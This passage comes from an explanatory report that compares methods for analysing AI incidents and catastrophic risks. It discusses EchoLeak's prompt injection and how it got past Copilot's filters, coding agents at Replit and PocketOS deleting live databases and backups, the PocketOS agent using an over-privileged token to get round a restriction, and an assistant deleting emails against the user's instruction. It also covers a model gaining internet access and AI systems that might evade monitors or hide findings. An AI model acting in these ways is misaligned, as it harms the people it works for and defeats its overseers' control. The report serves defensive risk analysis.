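One of the flaws shows the kind of problem STPA finds. The system compared each new list of closures with the previous list and added any differences to the map. If it failed to add a closure, that closure was still in both lists at the next comparison, so the system found no difference and did not retry the update. Google Maps could then show a street as open during a parade. Klein and colleagues say that no component failed, which isn't quite right because an update has to fail first. But the closure stayed missing because the software was designed as if the previous list always matched the map, and it had no feedback from the map.

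These figures come from people who teach and promote STPA at Google, and they may have picked an unusually successful example. Nobody can observe the outages that the fixes prevented. A program that updates a map is also much easier to describe than a language model whose behaviour its developers can't fully predict. The figures are reasonable evidence that a small team can find real design flaws in a few days, but we can't use them to estimate how many the same team would find in an AI system.

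Google's experience with training is less encouraging. The first workshop on control structures lasted two days, which Holthaus found was too short for people to learn how much detail to include. A later three-day workshop on the whole method filled up quickly, but only about half of those registered came. Most attendees enjoyed it but did not go on to use STPA on their own systems. Google responded with short recorded lessons and homework. In *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026), workshop participants outside Google drew a control structure from a primer on how engineers handle outages. A company that wants to use STPA should probably plan for an experienced analyst to lead the first few attempts.

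### Limits of the method

STPA does not estimate how likely each scenario is. Leveson and Thomas argue that probabilities make sense only for random events, and that software errors and human decisions are not random. Klein adds on the podcast that probabilities are very hard to estimate accurately without many samples. Both points are fair, and the missing test posed the same difficulty in the fault tree for GPT-4o. But a company still has to decide what to fix first, and some parts of a system have useful records. OpenAI could, for instance, measure how long its rollbacks usually take.

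The lists of scenarios also get long. If each of the five parts in the GPT-4o structure had two commands, the analyst would have to consider 40 combinations of command and type (5 × 2 × 4), then look in four places for the causes of each. Jeffrey Snover, another Google engineer on the podcast, says the designers of a nuclear plant have to deal with every scenario, but this doesn't work for commercial software. Klein's team ranks scenarios by how many ways they can occur and how much it would cost to prevent them.

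This is practical, but the number of ways something can happen is a poor guide to its likelihood, because one common cause can matter more than ten rare ones. Klein says his team usually does only about 20% of an STPA because it finds so much by then. That is sensible if the alternative is no analysis, but it gives up the comprehensive list that Klein and colleagues describe as the method's output. Carlucci and colleagues decided not to rank their findings, because they lacked the data and did not want to suggest false precision. They leave the ranking to companies that have records of their own incidents.

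Two competent analysts can also draw different structures for the same system. Someone else might have added OpenAI's researchers as a sixth part of the GPT-4o structure, or not treated the evaluators as a separate controller, and would then have found somewhat different scenarios. Carlucci and colleagues accept that this is true of their own analysis, but say the method makes such judgements visible so that others can challenge them. This is an advantage over an unexplained opinion, but it helps only if someone does challenge the judgements. It is therefore worth having a second person draw the structure independently before the team lists any unsafe control actions.

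An outsider's analysis depends on what the company discloses. Rismani and colleagues chose their cases partly because they could work closely with the development teams. Carlucci and colleagues could do more of their analysis from public documents than they had expected, but they could not confirm that any of the hazards they identified occur in practice. The GPT-4o analysis relies on OpenAI's description of its own mistake, which is unusually frank but omits who made the decision and what the testers wrote. An outside analyst can still produce a good list of questions for the company to answer.

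In STPA, an attacker is one possible cause among many. If someone had flooded ChatGPT with false thumbs-up ratings, the analyst would have listed this as wrong feedback, next to users' genuine liking for flattery. An independent measure of sycophancy would have helped in both cases, so a company can often choose good defences without knowing whether it faces an attack. But STPA would give the analyst little help in predicting what the attacker would try next or what it would cost, which an attack tree covers much better. Qi and colleagues list several studies that use a version of STPA adapted for security. FRAM has a more serious problem with adversaries, because its users assume that people and systems are doing their best in imperfect conditions. Carlucci and colleagues say this would not be true of an AI agent deliberately trying to avoid its controls.

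## Choosing a method and checking the choice

In the GPT-4o case, STPA led to questions that a fault tree did not, but one incident analysed in hindsight can't show which method is better in general. A few studies have tried several methods on the same system, which is a fairer test.

### What direct comparisons found

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran a controlled experiment to compare fault trees, STPA, and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which the analyst lists how each part of a system could fail. The participants were 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, most of whom had little experience of safety analysis. The students wrote safety requirements for the software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. They worked in three groups of seven, and each group used every method once, on a different system each time. They had two hours of training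 and two hours of work per method.

| Method | Share of all requirements reported | Share of all types of requirement | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

STPA did significantly better than both other methods and took significantly longer, so Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call it more effective but less efficient. "Less efficient" is a little harsh, because the groups using STPA produced about 23% of all the requirements per hour, compared with 21% for FMEA and 16% for fault trees. The students found the three methods about equally easy to use.

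The measure has problems, though. The shares in the first column add up to 100%, which suggests that a requirement found with two methods was counted twice. If so, the column compares the lengths of the lists but doesn't show how much they overlapped. Nobody checked the lists against known hazards, so a group could score well by writing down many minor requirements. The results also come from nine group reports, not 21 independent analyses.

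None of the three systems used machine learning, and the experiment did not include attack trees or staged models. A train door also has a fairly clear specification, which a chatbot often lacks. The experiment is reasonable evidence that STPA prompts beginners to think of more kinds of problem, which is probably true for AI too, but it is much weaker evidence that they would find the most important ones.

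Another comparison was less favourable to STPA. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applied both methods to a system that brakes a car automatically to avoid a collision. Together they found 30 distinct hazards, of which STPA missed eight and FMEA missed 11. STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for delayed or missing signals. FMEA gave each hazard a risk score, which STPA has no step for.

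In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied FMEA and STPA to a system closer to current AI, an image generator. They analysed how its training data was prepared, how it was combined with safety filters, and how a filmmaker used it. Each method produced 47 entries in total. With both methods, they noticed that a filter for non-English text might also remove new English words, which often come from marginalised groups. They noticed only with STPA that the ethics team might send its filtering requirements to the product team too late.

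The equal totals mean little, because one person led all six analyses and none was meant to be complete. Rismani and colleagues also warn that results can differ drastically depending on which parts of a system the analyst includes. Leaving out the training team, for example, may therefore harm an analysis more than choosing the wrong method.

Apparently nobody has yet applied all four methods to the same AI incidents, so for now the choice has to depend mostly on whether an incident has what each method requires.

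### Four methods on four incidents

In the table below, "published" means that someone has applied the method, or a closely related one, to the incident. "Partly published" means that a published analysis gives the causes but doesn't arrange them according to the method. The other entries are inferences from the known facts, and no outside study has tested them.

| Incident | Kill chain | Attack tree | Fault tree | STPA |
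|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Published. Finds the order of the steps, but overstates the chances to stop them. | Finds other ways in and out that an attacker could switch to. Misses how much time defenders have. | Partly published. Finds the defences that all had to fail. Their failure rates would be invented. | Finds that Copilot treated an outsider's text as instructions. Misses the attacker's next move. |
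| Air Canada | Forced. The customer carries out the reconnaissance. | Forced. Nobody had the goal at the top of the tree. | Finds that a wrong answer did harm only because nobody corrected it in time. | Finds that the airline needed a way to learn of wrong answers. Misses how common they were. |
| Replit | Forced. One deletion fills two phases, and recovery has no place. | Forced, unless the analyst also fears planted instructions. | Partly published. Finds the combination of a bad command and access to live data. | Partly published. Finds a freeze that nobody could enforce. |
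| GPT-4o | Forced. OpenAI's own stages become an attacker's. | Forced. Leads to a search for false ratings. | Describes the launch in hindsight, but gives no useful probabilities. | Finds that users' ratings influenced both the training and the launch. Gives no priorities. |

Brodt and colleagues supplied the stages for EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (2025) adds the defences that the attack got past: a filter for injected instructions, a mechanism that removed links, and a list of approved web domains. The researchers got past the list by sending the data through a Microsoft service on it. These defences would sit under an AND gate in a fault tree, but their failure rates on ordinary email would be a poor guide to how often they fail under deliberate attack.

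The two published analyses of Replit differ slightly in emphasis. *Rethinking Autonomy* (2025) lists four contributing factors besides the agent's own errors: poor separation of test and live systems, excessive permissions, too much trust in an opaque tool, and no human check on critical operations. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) treats the agent's access to live data during development work as the decisive problem. Three of the four factors would fit in a fault tree, but too much trust would not because, like flattery, it is a matter of degree.

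### Five questions to ask in order

Based on the table, the analyst can choose a main method by answering the following five questions about the incident in order.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did someone pursue a harmful goal? | Attack tree or staged model | Fault tree or STPA |
| 2. Did anyone or anything cross a boundary meant to keep it out? | With an adversary, the kill chain or one of its successors | With an adversary, an attack tree, or the chain by Nimmo and Hutchins for scams and harassment |
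| 3. Was there time to act between steps? | With an adversary, a staged model to plan detection and response | Defences that work automatically, which an attack tree or fault tree can help choose |
| 4. Did any part fail to meet its specification? | Fault tree | STPA |
| 5. Do usable frequencies exist? | Fault tree with probabilities | Fault tree without probabilities, or STPA |

Whether there was an adversary is the first question because a wrong answer does the most damage, and neither answer is a safe default. Wang and colleagues assigned root causes to 199 incidents that involved agents. Untrusted instructions, the cause behind prompt injection, accounted for 82 of them (41%), but the next three most common causes involved no injected instructions. If the evidence doesn't show whether there was an adversary, a fault tree is probably the best place to start, because the analyst can include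 an attack as one possible cause and remove it later.

The fourth question is the hardest to answer for AI. GPT-4o's flattery went against OpenAI's Model Spec, so in one sense the model failed its specification, but it passed every test OpenAI required for launch. For this purpose, the analyst should count only requirements that somebody was checking, and by that standard nothing failed.

Wang and colleagues include another awkward case. A user had told an assistant built on OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete but not to delete any itself. When the assistant shortened its record of a long session, it lost that instruction and then deleted over 200 emails. This clearly went against what the user had asked, but shortening the record is a normal way for an agent to handle a long session, and it inevitably loses some information. A fault tree would show the lost instruction as a fault, but STPA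 would be better for working out why a safety instruction was stored in the same place as everything else.

For the fifth question, a frequency is usable only with a count of how often the system was used in similar conditions. Air Canada could have produced such a frequency by checking a sample of its chatbot's answers against its fare rules.

### A deletion that looks like a break-in

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) describes an incident for which the answers are mixed. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS was working on a test system when it ran into a problem with its login details. In an unrelated file, it found a token (a password for software) that gave far more access than the task needed. It then deleted the storage volume that held the company's live database and its backups. The hosting provider, Railway, recovered the data from its own backups.

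Nobody wanted the data gone, so the answer to the first question is no. The kill chain would be a poor choice because there is no adversary to come back with recognisable tools, even though the agent got past a restriction as an intruder would and an analyst could easily describe its search for a token as reconnaissance. The bypass still matters, because an agent that got around one obstacle may get around the next.

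There was probably little time to act. Railway later changed its system to delay deletions, which gives customers a chance to notice a mistake before it takes effect. On the fourth question, the agent failed to follow its instructions, while the token and the storage service apparently worked as designed. No usable frequencies exist, because nobody knows how many similar tasks agents complete without deleting anything.

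Given these answers, a fault tree without probabilities is the better choice. The data would be permanently lost only if the agent issued the command, a token allowed it, and no copy of the data survived. The tree also shows a common cause, since one command removed both the database and the backups beside it. In February 2026, a coding agent at DataTalks.Club similarly deleted a database and its automated snapshots. Amazon's support staff restored the data from an internal copy a day later.

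In two of the three deletions the study describes (Replit is the exception), the agent also destroyed the customer's own backups. Three well-known accidents are not a representative sample, but they are a good reason not to treat the loss of a database and the loss of its backups as independent. In all three cases, the data survived in a layer the agent couldn't reach.

The fault tree doesn't explain why such a powerful token was in that file. An analyst could use STPA for this one event and ask who decides what each token can do, and how that person would find out that a token allowed too much. This is much less work than an STPA of the whole company.

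### How a wrong choice shows

A poor fit is usually visible in the finished analysis. With a staged model, the most common sign is that the analyst has filled the phases by renaming ordinary events. Analysts are tempted to do this because a sequence is easy to understand. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. One said that people "often think very linearly" and want to know that X causes Y and Y causes Z.

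One check is to have two people fill in the phases separately. If they disagree about which events belong in a phase, the phases probably don't describe the incident. They can also cross out the names of the phases and see whether any recommendation changes. If none does, an ordinary timeline would have been just as useful.

An analyst who has to invent probabilities has probably chosen a method that needs data nobody has. Another interviewee said of such risks that "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely". FMEA makes this problem easy to overlook, because the analyst scores severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplies the scores. A rare disaster might score 10 × 2 × 5 = 100, and a frequent nuisance 2 × 10 × 5 = 100. If the analyst raises the disaster's likelihood from 2 to 4, its total doubles. The analyst should change each guess by a plausible amount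 and see whether the same fixes still rank highest. If they don't, the ranking depends on guesses and the company shouldn't rely on it.

An analysis may also end by blaming the last person who used the system. Any method that follows events in order makes this more likely, because the last event before the harm is often something the user did. It helps to ask whether a different, reasonably careful person in the same position could have done the same thing. Lemkin's team did not know that their tests and their customers shared a database, and other Replit customers could easily have made the same mistake. Blaming the user in such a case leaves the cause of the mistake unfixed.

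STPA tends to go wrong differently, by producing a long list of hazards with no priorities. Torkildson, Li and colleagues (2018) had this problem in *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat*, which compared three methods on a three-metre model of an autonomous ship. They suggest using STPA to find the hazards and then assessing some of them with a method that rates risks. A team that has completed all four steps of STPA but can't say what it would fix first still has more analysis to do.

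### Combining attacks and accidents

Some companies have to consider attacks and accidents together. The token at PocketOS, for example, would have been just as useful to someone who had planted instructions for the agent. Two families of methods cover both.

Young and Leveson introduced STPA-Sec, a version of STPA for security, in 2013. The steps are similar, but according to *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020), the analyst concentrates on controlling a system's vulnerabilities instead of avoiding threats. When looking for the causes of an unsafe command, the analyst also considers whether someone could have deliberately tampered with or blocked the feedback. On the model ship, Torkildson and colleagues found that an attacker could jam the wireless connection so that an order from shore to change speed arrived too late. A ship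 that slows itself down when it loses contact would be safer against both jamming and an ordinary loss of signal.

There is some evidence that this approach finds what an attack tree finds. *An STPA-based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* (2020) compared the approach's results for software updates in cars with a published attack tree. All ten attack methods in the tree matched at least one of the approach's loss scenarios, and some kinds of loss scenario had no match in the tree. But the people who proposed the approach also made the comparison, and a broadly worded scenario can match almost any attack.

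Torkildson and colleagues point out that STPA-Sec can miss weaknesses that leak information without disturbing any command, such as poor encryption of stored data. AI assistants can leak data this way too, as in EchoLeak, where Copilot could keep answering questions normally while the data left. Torkildson and colleagues listed "loss of information" as a loss from the start, which helped them find some threats of this type, but they still recommend adding a method designed for security. They also concluded that none of the three methods they tried would be enough for a system that learns, which would need continuous checks as it changed. There is little experience to draw on, since only five of the 31 papers in Qi and colleagues' survey dealt with security.

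An attack-fault tree puts an attacker's steps and accidental failures in the same diagram. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (2024) argues against giving every event a probability and calculating one overall risk, because safety and security often have different measures and a single number hides the difference. It keeps the measures separate and looks for the attacks that offer the best trade-offs between them.

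The coding agent in the earlier fault tree illustrates this. In that tree, permanent data loss required a destructive command (0.01 a year), write access (0.5) and no usable backup (0.1). Suppose an attacker can spend $2,000 to plant instructions that guarantee the command, and another $7,000 to steal a second login that guarantees no backup survives. These costs, like the figures in the tree, are illustrative.

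| Cause | Cost to the attacker | Chance of permanent loss | With separate test and live databases | With backups that no stolen login can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | None | 0.0005 a year | 0.00002 a year | 0.0005 a year |
| Planted command | $2,000 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.05 |
| Planted command and stolen login | $9,000 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

There is no single best attack here, because the cheaper one is less likely to work. An attack that cost $12,000 and worked 40% of the time would be worse than the $9,000 attack on both counts, so the analyst could ignore it. In the table, separate databases reduce every risk by a factor of 25, whereas the better backups help only against the more expensive attack. In practice, the backups might also help against accidents like the one at PocketOS.

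The attack figures are less trustworthy than the accident figures. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey of such diagrams, calls the use of probabilities in security fault trees debatable, and describes an approach that focuses on how a system can fail. A combined analysis can also hide conflicts between safety and security, a danger Torkildson and colleagues take from work published in 1999. Railway's delay may be one such conflict, because it protects customers from accidental deletion but could also slow the removal of leaked data.

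A staged model can still be useful within such a tree, as long as the analyst applies it only to the attack branch. In a version of the PocketOS case with an attacker, someone plants instructions, and the agent reads and follows them, uses the token, and deletes the volume. These stages help the company work out where it could notice the attack and what it could learn from a failed attempt. An honest mistake shares only the last two stages, and nothing before the agent uses the token would look like an attack.

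For this reason, a company that has to choose should usually start by narrowing the token's access and delaying deletion. These measures protect against both planted instructions and the agent's own mistakes, whereas a filter for planted instructions does nothing about the mistakes. The case for the filter gets stronger if the company's agent reads a lot of text from strangers, or if an attacker could do harm without the token.

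## Catastrophic scenarios that have no incident record

The five questions for choosing a method start from an incident, but some of the harms people worry about most have never happened. For these harms, an analyst has to imagine the sequence of events and judge how likely each event is, and the choice of method can greatly change the answer.

Suppose an analyst splits a catastrophe into four steps, gives each an even chance of following from the one before, and gets a probability of about 6%. A second analyst splits the same story into eight steps, also gives each an even chance, and gets 0.4%. To match the first estimate, the second analyst would have had to give each step about a 70% chance, but analysts can easily forget that smaller steps should be more likely. Estimates for ordinary break-ins could be compared with the number that occur, but a catastrophe without precedent offers no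 such check. Both analysts may also have missed other routes to the same outcome, which would make both estimates too low.

### Putting a price on AI-assisted ransomware

Deliberate cyberattacks are probably the most favourable case for estimating harm step by step. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a project led by the AI risk organisation SaferAI, estimated how much AI could add to the yearly cost of nine kinds of attack. Each estimate multiplies four quantities:

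yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

The chance that an attack succeeds is itself a product of the chances of succeeding at each step, as in the kill chain, but the steps are tactics from MITRE ATT&CK. Murray and colleagues include a tactic only if failing at it would stop the attack. They decided against attack trees because a tree for one company's network would reveal little about other networks, and experts would have had to estimate too many numbers.

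Their most detailed example concerns ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Criminal groups of about ten people break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, steal their data and then encrypt it. These are the estimates for attackers who get no real help from AI:

| Step | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Get in through a flaw in an internet-facing system | 60% |
| Run malicious code | 50% |
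| Gain administrator rights | 70% |
| Find valuable systems and data | 85% |
| Reach other machines | 65% |
| Collect the data | 90% |
| Stay in contact with the malware | 90% |
| Send the data out | 85% |
| Encrypt the files | 80% |
| All nine | 6.4% |

With 10 such groups each making 200 attempts a year, and about $0.8 million of harm per success, the total harm is about $102 million a year. Most of this is recovery costs, since the estimate assumes that only 30% of victims pay.

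Some of these inputs are little more than educated guesses. The number of groups could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 40. Murray and colleagues estimated 150 attempts from the groups' working hours and 350 from past successes, and settled on 200. But they could check whether the result was realistic. It implies that each gang member brings in about $210,000 a year before costs, which is believable. Scaling the ransoms up to all ransomware criminals gives about $600 million a year, compared with a published figure of $813 million for 2024. These checks can't confirm the individual steps, but they would probably have exposed a total that was wrong by a factor of 100.

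If AI made each of the nine steps a tenth more likely to succeed, the overall chance of success would more than double, to about 15%. To estimate how much AI helps, Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks. This took so much of the experts' time that the researchers did it only for the ransomware example. They also had a language model play five experts with different backgrounds for all nine kinds of attack.

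The simulated experts' most likely total for the ransomware example was about $103 million a year for the AI of October 2025 (90% range $9 million to $1.7 billion). It was $196 million for AI that could solve every task in the benchmarks (range $30 million to $2.9 billion). Neither figure is directly comparable with the $102 million, which comes from multiplying single best guesses rather than sampling from ranges. The human experts expected much larger increases, in some cases more than ten times larger.

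In two of the nine scenarios, the estimated harm fell when attackers had the AI of 2025, partly because the simulated experts thought unreliable tools could get in the attackers' way. The experts also gave narrower ranges for attacks with AI than for attacks without it. This removed some of the most expensive outcomes from the average, so part of the fall came from how the estimates were produced. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, though they think the results can help people compare risks.

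This approach suits deliberate misuse because ATT&CK supplies a list of steps that many defenders already use, and there are years of records of real attacks. Attackers also have to complete most of the steps, and a criminal's need for money gives the analyst something to check. The approach is harder to apply where there are no records. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateurs attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. If this has never happened, the number of attackers and the number of attempts are both zero, and they stay at zero after any percentage increase. Murray and colleagues say that entirely new kinds of attack would need a different method.

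### The case against counting steps

Loss of control is a much harder subject. Carlucci and colleagues, in their study of coding agents inside an AI company, use the term for a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop an AI system's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They concluded that every part of the SaferAI approach fails here, because there is no agreed list of steps, no past catastrophe to count, and no mature way to measure what AI systems tend to do rather than what they can do. They also object to both event trees and fault trees because there may be no triggering event.

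The missing list is the easiest of these problems to fix. Intruders were breaking into networks long before MITRE catalogued their tactics, and someone could draw up a similar catalogue for loss of control. But whoever compiled it would have to imagine most of its contents, whereas MITRE could draw on real intrusions.

The lack of past catastrophes is a more serious problem, because we can infer very little about their rate from a short record without any. A common rule of thumb is that if something has not happened in n trials, its true rate is probably below 3/n. Suppose ten companies have each run advanced AI agents for three years without a catastrophe. That makes 30 company-years, so the record is compatible with a rate of up to 10% a year per company. Even this limit assumes that next year's systems will resemble those of the last three years, which seems unlikely.

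The definition of loss of control also matters. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) compares several. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report describes systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". An episode that lasted one afternoon could meet the first definition but not the second, so an analyst may find incidents to study under the first and none under the second.

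The third problem, measuring what AI systems tend to do, doesn't arise in the ransomware example. Ransomware gangs earn their money by attacking, so analysts can assume they are inclined to attack. An AI system, however, may be able to disable a monitor but never do so, or do so only in rare circumstances that no test has reproduced.

### Sudden and accumulating loss of control

Barrett and colleagues also review the ways people might lose control of AI. In a decisive loss, an AI system takes over quickly and openly. In an accumulative loss, threats and weaknesses build up until some event triggers the loss of control. The loss can also be active, where the AI system undermines human control, or passive, where people stop exercising meaningful oversight.

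A staged model is most plausible for a sudden, active loss. A system might have to gain access, avoid detection and reach something important, and defenders could try to stop it at each point. The model is least plausible for a gradual, passive loss. For example, a company's reviewers might miss 5% of the harmful changes an agent makes to the company's code, and that share might grow by a tenth each month as the agent produces more code. After two years they would miss about half, but an analyst looking back would struggle to name the month when the trouble started.

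On this account, an accumulating loss may still end with a triggering event, so the objection to event trees is slightly too strong. The analyst could begin the tree with that event, but by then reviewers are missing half the harmful changes and most of the good opportunities to act have passed. It would be more useful to track the share of harmful changes that reviewers miss and agree in advance on a level at which the company has to slow the agent down.

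10%, 20% and 50% would not be stages in an attack, even if an analyst labelled them as stages, because nobody needs to reach them to achieve a goal. The company can also return to a lower percentage by hiring more reviewers.

STPA suits this type of problem better because it deals with feedback that is late, missing or misleading, but it does not yet cover the whole subject. Barrett and colleagues developed their prompts for a simple system with one controller. They leave out groups of AI agents and systems that modify their own training, and they say it is an open question whether the framework would work for artificial general intelligence. Many of the most extreme scenarios involve these kinds of systems.

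### What rough numbers can do

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, argue for estimating anyway. Probabilistic risk assessment, an established practice in nuclear power and aerospace, estimates how likely a chain of events is and how bad its result would be. Wisakanto and colleagues accept much of the criticism, and say that fault trees can be insufficient for AI because an AI system doesn't divide neatly into parts with known failure rates and may fail in new ways.

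Their solution is to ask for less precision. An assessor puts each scenario into one of nine bands of likelihood, most of which span a factor of ten, and one of six levels of severity. A table then converts the two into a risk level from 0 to 9. To choose a likelihood, the assessor breaks the scenario into conditional steps, as in this simplified example:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)

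For each scenario, the assessor has to write down the evidence, the assumptions and how far the estimate would change if an important assumption were wrong. Suppose two assessors put the probability of the same catastrophe at one in 100 and one in 10,000. The totals alone give them little to discuss, but comparing the steps behind them may show that they disagree only about whether a monitor would notice the problem, which the company could test. Murray and colleagues give the same reason for publishing numbers they don't want anyone to rely on.

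The bands can, however, make the final risk level look much more precise than it is. If a scenario has four steps and the estimate for each could lie anywhere in a tenfold band, the product could vary by a factor of 10,000. Wisakanto and colleagues also report the highest risk level among the scenarios for each part of the assessment, so that averaging doesn't hide a severe risk. This is sensible, but the highest level can only stay the same or rise as assessors add scenarios. A company that searches more thoroughly for dangers may therefore appear to have a more dangerous system.

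Rough numbers are more useful for choosing between safeguards. An event tree starts with a triggering event and branches on whether each safeguard works. Suppose the trigger is an AI system gaining access it should not have. Monitoring misses this 20% of the time, and staff respond too late to 10% of the cases it catches. These numbers are illustrative.

| Change | Missed | Caught too late | Total not contained |
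|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% | 28% |
| Halve the misses | 10% | 9% | 19% |
| Halve the late responses | 20% | 4% | 24% |

If the two improvements cost the same, improving monitoring is the better choice here, whether the trigger occurs once a year or once a century. A company can therefore compare these safeguards without a record of past catastrophes, although the lack of one makes it hard to decide how much to spend on them. The company could also estimate both failure rates by running drills.

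The drills would be much less informative if the AI system behaved differently in them than in real use, or learned to avoid the monitor. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that an AI system's chance of failure can change as it finds and exploits new weaknesses. A 20% miss rate measured in last month's drill might then greatly underestimate the rate for a newer system.

Neither side of this argument has much of a track record. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that people have so far made comparatively little use of established risk and hazard methods for the most advanced AI. For now, it seems reasonable to use rough numbers to find disagreements and compare safeguards, but not to treat an estimate of the overall probability of catastrophe as a measurement. A company that refuses to estimate anything will still set priorities, but others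 will find its reasons harder to check.

### When the AI system is the intruder

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access without the help of an outside attacker. The incident was not a catastrophe, but many imagined catastrophes include a step in which a model gains such access.

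The six assumptions behind staged models give a mixed result for a case like this.

| Assumption | Does it hold? |
|---|---|
| Adversary | Not necessarily. Gaining access doesn't show that the model was pursuing a harmful goal. |
| Boundary | Yes, but in reverse. The boundary is there to keep the model in. |
| Necessity | Partly. A model needs a connection to do harm elsewhere, but not to damage the company's own code. |
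| Time | It depends on how quickly someone notices. |
| Return | Yes. Another copy of the same model could do the same thing. |
| Reconstruction | Probably. The company runs the model and can record its actions, provided that the model can't alter the records. |

The adversary assumption is the most important one and the hardest to settle. The coding agent at PocketOS got past a restriction while trying to finish an ordinary task, and a research model could do the same. If a model instead has a harmful goal, the company should also expect it to hide what it is doing.

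Unlike the defenders of 2009, a company can run the intruder again when the intruder is an AI model. It can put a copy of the model in a sealed environment, block the first route and see whether the copy looks for another. This would be good evidence of whether the model searches for alternatives, but weaker evidence of its goal, because a model that detected the test might behave well.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now runs its frontier training without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. Such testing is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but similar models may overlook the same ones, and a tester with a harmful goal might not report what it finds.

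OpenAI can also stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but that doesn't include the time needed to notice the problem and decide what to do.

The September event shows that at least one step in these scenarios can happen, so an analyst who had rated that step as nearly impossible should revise the estimate, although the event does not provide a rate. If companies publish enough detail about such events, someone could eventually draw up the list of steps that Carlucci and colleagues found missing. That list would mainly cover cases in which an AI system crosses a boundary. A gradual loss of control may not produce such an event, so companies would have to publish different evidence, such as how many harmful changes their reviewers miss and whether that number is rising.
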